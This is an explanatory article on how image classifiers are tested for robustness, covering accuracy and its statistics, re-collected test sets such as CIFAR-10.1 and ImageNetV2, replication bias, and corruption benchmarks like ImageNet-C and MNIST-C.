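# Testing the robustness of image classifiers: shifted, adversarial and generated test images, and whether accuracy is an adequate measure

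## Classifiers, test sets and accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. In robustness testing, researchers measure how far accuracy falls when they alter or replace the test images in ways that leave the right answer plain to a person. For example, one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, scores 94% on the usual test images, 75% on corrupted copies of them and 0% on copies that an adversary has perturbed.

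### From pixels to a label

To a computer, an image is a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255. A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three of these numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 in all. The classifier turns them into one score for each class. The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) describe the simplest design, in which each score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers plus a constant. With ten classes, this design has 30,720 weights and ten constants. A neural network chains many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step between them.

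Scores can have any size and sign. A formula called softmax converts the scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_i}}$$

The Stanford slides work through a picture of a cat with three possible classes. The classifier gives "cat" a score of 3.2 and the two other classes 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The output label is the class with the largest probability, so here the classifier is wrong. Researchers commonly take that largest probability as the classifier's confidence, in this case 0.87. (Nothing in the calculation guarantees that answers with confidence 0.87 are right 87% of the time.)

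Developers train the classifier by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the probabilities fit the known labels of the training images. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which is 2.04 for the cat. A ten-class classifier that gave every class the same probability would have a loss of about 2.3, and a loss near zero means a probability near one for the correct class. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the slope of the loss with respect to each score, which is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The slope is 0.13 − 1 = −0.87 for the cat score and +0.87 for the score of the class the classifier wrongly chose. A training step therefore raises the cat score and lowers the other, and these changes shrink as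 the probability of the correct class approaches one.

The loss depends only on how well the classifier's predictions match the labels. If green grass in the background helps distinguish horses from ships, training will tend to produce weights that respond to grass.

### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the evidence on robustness comes from three public benchmarks. A benchmark here is a fixed set of labelled images, divided into one part for training and one for testing.

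| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (challenge subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Handwritten digits | Animals and vehicles | Objects and animals |
| Format | 28 × 28, greyscale | 32 × 32, colour | Larger colour photographs of varying size |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Held-out images | 10,000 test | 10,000 test | 50,000 validation, 100,000 test |

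MNIST's digits come from two groups of writers, employees of the US Census Bureau and high school students. Before MNIST, classifiers trained on the employees' digits misclassified under 1% of the employees' other digits and about 10% of the students'. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups about evenly in both the training and the test set. This made the benchmark fairer, but it removed the only test the data offered of how well a classifier performs on a new group of writers. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 errors in 10,000 digits, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, report that researchers regard MNIST as essentially "solved".

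The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that "automobile" includes SUVs, "truck" means only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. The images come from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million thumbnails that its makers gathered by entering nouns into search engines. Paid students picked out the ones that showed their class properly. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, traced each image back to its search word and found that the most common one in the airplane class was "stealth_bomber", which makes the class a rather unusual sample of airplanes.

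ImageNet is a database of about 14 million images in 21,841 categories, but papers on classification nearly always use the name for a 1,000-class subset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset. Its photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed its class. A hand check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels. The choice of classes is lopsided, with 120 dog breeds among the thousand, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) remarks that the reasons for it are not entirely clear. Because the organisers keep the test labels hidden, most published "test" accuracies on ImageNet are measured on the 50,000 validation images. "Accuracy" without a qualifier counts an answer as right only if the correct class has the highest score. Some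 papers also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five with the highest scores.

### What accuracy estimates

For a classifier $f$ and a test set of $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, accuracy is an average of ones and zeros:

$$\mathrm{acc}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the predicted label is correct and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is this average on a benchmark's original test set.

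Accuracy on those 10,000 images is of interest mainly as an estimate of the probability that $f$ will be right on a further image from the same source, which statisticians write as $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)=y]$. The distribution $D$ stands for the whole process that produced the labelled images, which for CIFAR-10 includes the search words, the search engines of the time and the students' judgement. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the average on the test set is a valid estimate of this probability: the test images had no influence on the classifier, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

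In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the separation of training from test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. When the makers of a benchmark split one pool of images at random, the training and test images come from the same source. Anyone who uses the test score to predict accuracy on future images must assume that those images will come from that source too. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) write in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that this same-distribution assumption "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

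Even when the assumption holds, the estimate carries sampling error. If a classifier gets 1,800 of 2,000 test images right, its measured accuracy is 90%, and Recht and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 88.6% to 91.3%. They use the Clopper-Pearson method, which includes every true accuracy for which the chance of 1,800 or more correct answers and the chance of 1,800 or fewer are both at least 2.5%. A rougher calculation gives nearly the same interval: the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 2000}$, or 0.67 percentage points, so the margin of 1.96 standard errors is 1.3 points on either side. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so with 10,000 images it would be about 0.6 points. An accuracy drop of five points on test sets of this size needs some explanation other than sampling error.

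The interval accounts only for random sampling from $D$, and a deployed system may receive images from a different source. Hornischer (2026) gives the typical example of a model trained on data from a few hospitals and then used at many. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the processes that produce the training images and the test images. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) collects examples of the failures that can result. One model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays owed its performance partly to incidental details such as hooks at the edges of the images. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease had matched certified ophthalmologists, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Relying on either system's test score in deployment requires the same-distribution assumption, which a test set from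 the original source cannot check.

Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, argues that the line between the same source and a different one is arbitrary, since every image outside the training set is new to the classifier, and that distance in pixels is a poor guide to difficulty. Two photographs of one object from different angles may share hardly any pixel values and both be easy to classify. This is a fair objection to treating "in distribution" as a measurable property of a single image. It is a weaker objection to comparing documented procedures for producing images, and the harder tests below are comparisons of that kind.

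### Four kinds of harder test

In an invented example, a CIFAR-10-sized photograph shows a brown horse side-on in a field, and a classifier labels it correctly with confidence 0.97.

To build a re-collected test set, a researcher repeats the original procedure, with the same search words and labelling rules, instead of altering this photograph. The new photographs show other horses, perhaps including one facing half away from the camera.

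To make a transformed test set, a tester might take a photograph labelled "horse", change it by blurring it or rotating it 15 degrees, for example, and keep the label. She makes the same change for every classifier she tests.

To make an adversarial perturbation, a search program looks for small changes to the image's 3,072 numbers that cause this particular classifier to output "deer", while a person still sees the same horse, possibly a little grainy.

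To build a generated test set without starting from photographs, a researcher can ask an image generator for "a horse on a beach at dusk", or pose a three-dimensional model of a horse in rendering software. She then labels each image with what she specified. If the generator produces something closer to a donkey, the label is wrong and a classifier may be penalized for a sensible answer.

Spratling also tests classifiers on images of things outside the list of classes, and on images of nothing recognisable. A classifier should reject these images. Accuracy as defined above does not apply to this separate ability, because none of the available labels is correct.

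### Average case and worst case

The blurred horse and the perturbed horse differ in how the tester chose the change. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast formally. In an average-case test, the tester draws a change $c$ from a collection $C$ without looking at the classifier, and measures

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(c(x)) = y]\big]$$

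In a worst-case test, the tester searches for the change that does the most harm. The usual quantity is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation $\delta$ up to some size $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

The two figures can be far apart for the same classifier. Suppose each test image had 1,000 possible small changes and the classifier failed on one of them. A tester who picked changes at random would measure 99.9%, while one who always found the bad change would measure 0%. Which figure matters depends on whether anyone will choose images to cause errors. Government bodies plan for that possibility. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released for comment a draft by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026),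 *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which sets out a common vocabulary of attacks to inform future standards for assessing security.

Re-collected, transformed and generated test sets are normally average-case tests, but a tester can also make them worst-case tests by searching through rotations, or through instructions to a generator, for the ones that cause errors. Such a search can miss errors, so robust accuracy estimated by an attack may be too high but, sampling error aside, never too low.

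The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and it needs a way of measuring size, called a norm. Two are in common use, both usually applied after rescaling the pixel values to run from 0 to 1. The $\ell_\infty$ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions instead of two or three. Spratling lists the customary budgets:

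| | $\ell_\infty$ budget | $\ell_2$ budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.5 |

These budgets allow different kinds of change. On CIFAR-10, moving every value by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 gives a change with an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. A change to a single value that uses the whole $\ell_2$ budget moves it by half its range, about sixteen times what the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows. A robust accuracy therefore means very little unless its norm and budget are given.

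### Robust to what?

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness in general as a relation with four parts: what should stay stable, what varies, the range over which it varies, and how much instability is tolerable. Calling a classifier robust leaves most of these unstated. A claim that someone could check is, for example, that the classifier's accuracy falls by no more than three percentage points when the images are rotated by up to 15 degrees.

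For classifiers, the changes must also leave the correct label the same. Whether they do depends on the task. An upside-down horse is still a horse, but an upside-down 6 is a 9, and a classifier that still answered "6" would be wrong. Any kind of blur, if strong enough, removes the information needed to label the image. Every harder test therefore depends on a judgement about which changes should not affect the classifier's answer, and an error counts as brittleness only if that judgement is right.

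### Two questions about accuracy

Developers routinely measure clean accuracy, but harder tests take extra work. If classifiers with higher clean accuracy also did reliably better on the harder tests, someone choosing between two systems could compare their clean accuracies and skip those tests. Whether clean accuracy is a proxy for robustness may well differ between re-collected photographs and adversarial perturbations.

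Even if clean accuracy perfectly predicted accuracy on a harder test set, accuracy on the harder set could still be a poor measure of robustness. Suppose classifier A falls from 95% to 85% on a harder set and classifier B falls from 80% to 78%. A is right more often on the harder images, but B lost less accuracy, so either could be called more robust. One could instead ignore the correct label and measure how often the output stays the same when the image changes slightly, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do in one of their tests. But a classifier that labelled every image "horse" would be perfectly stable by that measure and only 10% accurate on CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues more generally that measuring robustness through accuracy "lacks a theoretical justification", and proposes a different measure.

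## Collecting a new test set like the original

A test score estimates accuracy on further images from the same source, so the most direct way to check it is to collect more images from that source. In 2018 Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, and all 30 classifiers they tried were less accurate on the new images, most by more than five percentage points. Researchers still dispute how much of such a drop is due to the classifiers, because it is very hard to repeat an image collection procedure exactly.

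### Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 test set

The new set, CIFAR-10.1, comes from the same pool of thumbnails as the old one, Tiny Images. The makers of CIFAR-10 had not used up the pictures filed under any of their search words, so there were plenty left to choose from. Recht and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. They traced each CIFAR-10 image to its search word, through its exact copy in Tiny Images, and kept the 25 most common words in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. Rarer words might have made the new set harder, since classifiers had seen few such images in training.
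2. One author played the part of the students who had picked the original images. This selector looked through the CIFAR-10 images for a word, then chose similar ones from the remaining pictures, following the original instruction sheet. This produced about 9,000 candidates.
3. Another author played the researchers who had checked the students' work, and threw out images that were unclear or broke the instructions. If a word then had too few images, the selector went back for more. Only "alley_cat" required a look at every picture left.
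4. From the approved images they drew a random sample in which each word had the same share as in CIFAR-10. "Tabby_cat", for example, supplies 1.78% of both sets. Matching only the ten classes would not have been enough, because a fire truck (usually red) looks quite unlike a dump truck.
5. They removed near-duplicates. For each new image they inspected the ten nearest images by $\ell_2$ distance, and discarded it if it nearly repeated another new image or anything in CIFAR-10. Then they drew replacements and checked again, until there was nothing left to remove.

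They ran no classifier on the images until the set was final. Seeing predictions earlier might have influenced which images they kept, and the set would then no longer have been independent of the classifiers being tested. They kept the final set small, at 2,021 images, partly because a larger one would have pushed the selector to include more doubtful images.

### The drop and the fitted line

The 30 classifiers range from simple methods that predate modern networks to the best published at the time. This selection shows the pattern:

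| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| DARC | 96.6% | 89.5% | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| AlexNet | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 | 1.7 |

The accuracy of VGG and ResNet, two widely used families of neural network, fell from about 93% on the old images to about 85% on the new ones. The same classifier ranked first on both sets, and none of the 30 moved more than four places.

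Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 30 pairs of accuracies, in percent:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.62 \times \mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 65.51$$

For a classifier that scores 93.0% on the original set, this gives 150.66 − 65.51, or about 85.2%, on the new one. The VGG network in the table scored 84.9%. (Accuracy above what such a line predicts is called effective robustness.) Each extra point on the original set goes with about 1.6 extra points on the new one, so better classifiers lose fewer points. Their error rates, however, tend to grow by a larger factor. DARC's error rate rose from 3.4% to 10.5%, about threefold, while AlexNet's less than doubled. AlexNet's decline is therefore larger when measured by subtracting accuracies, and DARC's is larger when measured by dividing error rates.

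A change in the mix of easy and hard images can by itself produce such a line. In an invented example, every classifier errs ten times as often on hard images as on easy ones, and hard images make up 10% of the old set and 25% of the new. A classifier that errs on 2% of easy images then errs on 3.8% of the old set and 6.5% of the new. The ratio of new to old error rates is about 1.7 for every classifier, so the ranking stays the same and each percentage point gained on the old set brings about 1.7 points on the new. Recht and colleagues offer a model of this kind only as an illustration. It cannot fully explain their results, because the actual ratios varied from 1.7 to about 3.

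They also tried several duller explanations:

- Sampling error, a little over a point either way on the new set, is too small.
- About 800 of the 10,000 original test images nearly repeat another CIFAR-10 image, mostly from the training set, and classifiers get almost all of these right. If a network scores 93% overall and 100% on that 8%, its accuracy $a$ on the rest satisfies $0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08$, so $a$ is 92.4%. That accounts for 0.6 points of a drop of eight.
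- Trying 175 combinations of training settings for a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new set only from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Adding half of the new images to the training set gave 85.1% and 85.4% on the other half in two trials, against 84.9% without them. (A thousand images among 50,000 may be too few to teach a network much.)

In the 2019 follow-up paper, they trained networks to tell which of the two sets an image came from. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance. In a small trial, people found the hardest images in the two sets about equally difficult. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, a 2019 paper on adapting classifiers to new images, says that researchers cannot even identify what changed between the two sets, let alone describe it mathematically.

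### The same experiment on ImageNet

The 2019 paper also introduced ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs, ten for each class. Recht and colleagues took them from Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had, and used only photographs uploaded in a similar period, because objects such as mobile phones have changed in appearance. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 images and tick the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is called its selection frequency.

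The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the researchers could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed within each class of the old set. They then sampled new images to match that distribution. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and a 152-layer ResNet from 78.3% to 67.0%. The ranking of the classifiers again changed little, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.11.

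From the same pool of photographs they built two more test sets, using different rules for choosing images:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand. A choice about how to build the sets, which most papers would leave to an appendix, therefore changed the average score by 14 points. This is about the same as the gap between the best network they tested and the weakest of those that came after AlexNet.

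### Did researchers overfit the old test sets?

When these studies appeared, researchers had been using the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for about a decade. A researcher changes a classifier, checks the test score and keeps the change if the score rises. Some of those gains will be luck on those particular images. This is overfitting through test-set reuse, and it breaks the condition that test images do not influence the classifier.

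To separate this from other causes, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ for accuracy on the old and new test sets, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ for accuracy on the sources behind them:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The term $A_S - A_D$ is the effect of reusing the original test set, plus some sampling error in that set. $A_D - A_{D'}$ is the effect of distribution shift, and $A_{D'} - A_{S'}$ is sampling error in the new set. Only the sum of the three terms is observable, so the effects of reuse and shift can't be separated for a single classifier. Comparing many classifiers helps, because the two causes should produce different patterns.

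On CIFAR-10, the Shake-Shake network leads the earlier 110-layer ResNet by 3.6 points on the old images and by 7.8 on the new. Luck from repeated tuning on the old images should have had the opposite effect. Later classifiers come after more rounds of tuning, so more of their gains would be lost on new images, and the fitted line would have a slope below one. Recht and colleagues concluded that distribution shift was the main cause of the drop in accuracy, and conjectured that the shift came from small differences in how human annotators had judged the images.

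Their evidence does not exclude every form of overfitting. If reuse of the original test set had inflated all classifiers' scores on it by about the same number of points, the slope would not show it. Testing for this would require images that the makers of the original test set had collected at the time and kept hidden.

Results from other benchmarks mostly agree with these findings. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a study of Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, in which the public leaderboard predicted the ranking on hidden data very well, even with thousands of teams. One possible reason is that researchers compare only a narrow range of similar classifiers. Another, which *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) mentions in a review of the evidence, is that a test set with many classes is harder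 to exploit. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that no earlier study had isolated the case where every classifier being compared is tuned directly on the test images, and says that such tuning is common.

### A bias in the replicated ImageNet set

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) accepted that ImageNetV2 was harder than the original test set and traced most of the difference to the step meant to make them equally hard, which matched images on how often workers selected them. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image. These estimates are too high as often as they are too low, but matching on them still makes the new set harder.

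An invented example shows why. Suppose 90% of workers would select a clear image and 50% would select a doubtful one. Suppose also that 90% of ImageNet's images are clear, because its makers had already filtered them, but only 20% of those in the raw Flickr pool are. A clear image then has a 19.4% chance of being selected by exactly eight of ten workers, and a doubtful one has a 4.4% chance.

| | Per 1,000 ImageNet images | Per 1,000 pool images |
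|---|---|---|
| Clear images with a score of 8 | 174 | 39 |
| Doubtful images with a score of 8 | 4 | 35 |
| Share of these that are clear | 98% | 52% |
| Share of new workers who would select them | 89% | 71% |

Even if a tester matches each ImageNet image scoring 8 with a pool image scoring 8, nearly half of her new images are doubtful ones that scored 8 by chance. A classifier that gets 80% of clear images and 50% of doubtful ones right would then have an accuracy of 79% on these ImageNet images and 66% on the new ones. Using more workers would help, since 99% of the pool images that 32 of 40 workers selected would be clear.

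Engstrom and colleagues derive a general formula for a simple case. Let the selection frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and let those in ImageNet follow the same curve with $\alpha + 1$. With $n$ workers per image, the replicated set is a blend:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}} \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{pool}}$$

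With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 29% of the new set looks like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers the share falls to 9%, and it never reaches zero however many workers are used.

The original scores cannot be used to detect this bias, because the tester chose the images for having those scores. So Engstrom and colleagues collected new scores from 40 workers per image. The new images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones in the original measurement (73% against 71%), but a lower one in the new measurement (80.7% against 85.2%). The bias also shows up in the original data, where the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points when they matched images on five workers' judgements instead of ten.

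They then estimated what accuracy would have been if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. The crudest method, simple reweighting with the 40 judgements, cut the average drop by about half, from 11.7 points to 5.7. That figure still contains some of the bias, because 40 judgements are noisy too. A standard statistical correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5, though this last figure depends on the model.

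After the correction, the slope of the ImageNet line is 1.01 ± 0.09 instead of 1.13 ± 0.05. The ImageNet results therefore no longer show that better classifiers have a larger advantage on the new images than on the original ones. They do not show that advantage shrinking much either, so they are still evidence against serious overfitting, though slightly weaker evidence than before.

The argument does not apply directly to CIFAR-10, because Recht and colleagues used no selection frequencies there. They matched the shares of search words, which they could count exactly. A loosely similar problem is still possible. The students and CIFAR-10's makers had checked the original images, while only two authors checked the new ones, and they may have been more tolerant of awkward pictures. Nobody has measured this effect, and the eight-point drop for ordinary networks has no comparable correction.

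Some of the ImageNet drop may also come from the scoring. Many photographs show several objects, but the benchmark accepts only one label. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) compared the labels of each image with $k$ valid labels to the classifier's $k$ highest-scoring classes. Across 315 classifiers, this substantially reduced the gap between the old and new sets. They attribute the effect to a greater share of multi-label images in ImageNetV2. They cite an earlier estimate, based on 1,000 images from each set, of 30.0% in the original and 34.4% in ImageNetV2. This difference alone could explain at most 4.4 points of the drop, and only if classifiers got every multi-label image wrong and every other image right.

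### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST allows a cleaner test because its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 disappeared. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered them by working out how the makers had cropped, shrunk and centred the original scans, adjusting their program until its output matched the known training digits. In the final version, QMNIST, no pixel differs from the original by more than 3 on the scale of 0 to 255, except in about 0.25% of digits, which are shifted by one pixel. One network had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test digits and 0.81% on their reconstructions, so the reconstruction does not make the digits harder.

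These are the error rates of classifiers trained on the ordinary MNIST training set:

| Classifier | Official 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (three most similar training digits vote) | 2.95% | 3.19% | +0.24 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | +0.33 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% | +0.41 |
| LeNet-5, an early convolutional network | 0.82% | 1.08% | +0.26 |
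| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | +0.16 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | +0.10 |

The changes are all in the same direction and all below half a point, so overfitting from 25 years of reuse can have inflated these MNIST scores only slightly. Even this small effect may have another cause, because the official 10,000 test images are not quite a random draw from the 60,000. Nearly half of the 10,000 come from 48 Census Bureau employees, whose digits are very clean.

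Yadav and Bottou also explain why rankings stay reliable for longer than scores. Two classifiers tested on the same images share the same hard cases, so only the images on which they disagree matter for the comparison. Suppose one makes 200 errors in 10,000 and the other 170, with 40 images that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. The evidence that the second is better remains sufficient at 95% confidence even when this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. After only 50 experiments, however, the margin of error on a single error rate is already half a percentage point either side of 2%, too wide to tell the two classifiers apart.

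### Mistakes to look for

Near-duplicates of training images can distort the comparison, hiding a drop in accuracy if they are in the new test set and exaggerating it if they are in the old one. The count depends on the definition of a duplicate. Recht and colleagues found that 8% of CIFAR-10's test images were near-duplicates, while Barz and Denzler found 3.25%. The website of Barz and Denzler's group, cvjena, offers ciFAIR-10, a version of the test set with those images replaced. Searching for duplicates only within classes is also a mistake. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), ImageNet's makers seem to have done so, which left copies of the same picture under different labels.

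Wrong labels can lower measured accuracy just as brittleness does, and the accuracy figure alone can't distinguish the two. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes CIFAR-10.2 as another re-collection from Tiny Images, with different annotators. Accuracy on it is about 10% lower than on CIFAR-10, but *Deephys* (2023) found that it contains many mislabelled images as well as difficult ones. Rechecking only the images that classifiers got wrong will bias the label corrections in the classifiers' favour. It is safer to mix random samples from the old and new sets and have the same people label them all without knowing which set each image came from.

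The mix of images within and between classes also needs checking. Only 8% of the images in the first release of CIFAR-10.1 were ships, because the 25 most common words covered that class less well than the others. The documentation (copied in ecosyste.ms' *CIFAR-10.1*, 2018) recommends a later version with exactly 200 images per class. Correcting the imbalance made little difference here, raising the weaker classifiers' accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

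A tester who matched the two sets on a measured quality, such as selection frequency, should measure it again with new annotators before trusting the match. Recht and colleagues advise benchmark builders to set aside an extra test set from the same collection and keep it hidden for several years. This can spare later researchers most of the trouble of matching a new set to the original.

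## Testing on transformed and corrupted images

A tester who alters existing test images, instead of collecting new ones, knows exactly how the harder set differs from the original. But she has to choose the alterations, and the scores depend heavily on that choice. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits, one ordinary network gets 98% of images right when light noise is added and 56% when the digits are moved.

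### Making a corruption benchmark

Most corruption benchmarks follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from ImageNet's validation images. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (as in dim light) and impulse noise (stray extreme pixels)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

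Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. The programs add random variation within each severity, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, giving 750,000 images.

To choose the corruptions for *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) began with 31 operations from earlier work. They trained networks on combinations of these to find groups that affected networks in much the same way, then kept 15 that differed both in appearance and in their effect on accuracy. Without this step, an average over the corruptions could count the same weakness several times.

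They gave each corruption a single severity, strong enough to cause errors but weak enough to leave the digit legible. They checked legibility by looking through the images, including a random sample of those that a plain network got wrong. They judged that a person would find most of the digits in that sample easy to recognize.

ImageNet-C's five severities show how a classifier's accuracy falls as corruption increases, but at the highest severity an image may no longer show what its label names. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering a network's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. An error on such an image isn't evidence of brittleness, but it counts as much as any other error in an average over all five severities. A careful tester would have people label a sample of images at each severity.

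The classifier also has to be trained without the test corruptions, or the test measures only how well it has learned them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask researchers who do it to say so clearly. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). They allow the usual training techniques, such as random cropping, although they acknowledge that cropping overlaps with shifting the image.

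### Corruption error

Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates gives more weight to fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of a baseline classifier. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $b$ for the baseline, which is AlexNet on ImageNet-C. The corruption error is

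$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^b_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any images. The relative version subtracts each classifier's clean error rate first, so it compares accuracy drops:

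$$\text{relative } \mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^b_{s,c} - E^b_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

Suppose the baseline misclassifies 40% of clean images and 70% of foggy ones, averaged over severities, while a newer network misclassifies 20% and 52%. The newer network's corruption error for fog is 52/70, or 74%. Its relative corruption error is 32/30, or 107%, because fog raised its error rate by 32 percentage points and the baseline's by 30.

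These invented figures resemble the real ones for a 50-layer ResNet, which has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that progress from AlexNet to ResNet had improved accuracy on corrupted images but had hardly changed robustness. A later design, ResNeXt-50, had nearly the same clean error as the ResNet (22.9% against 23.9%) but a lower relative mCE of 88.6.

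Papers do not always use these names the same way. *ODF-Net* (2026), which proposes a modified ResNet, reports an "mCE" without dividing by AlexNet's errors, and states that its figures are not comparable with normalised ones. On CIFAR-10-C, many papers report only the average accuracy over the corruptions.

### What happened on MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer adapted seven corruptions from ImageNet-C and its extras. They added four geometric changes (shear, scaling, rotation and translation) and four changes suited to digits: a stripe of inverted pixels down the middle, a dotted line, a zigzag, and an edge detector that leaves only outlines. They tested six classifiers that had not trained on any of these corruptions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the classifiers on some of the corruptions.

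| Corruption | Plain network | Adversarially trained network | Capsule network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.22 | 98.40 | 99.39 | 98.99 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 98.05 | 98.27 | 97.34 |
| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 57.47 | 85.45 | 97.10 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 44.64 | 19.67 | 98.08 |
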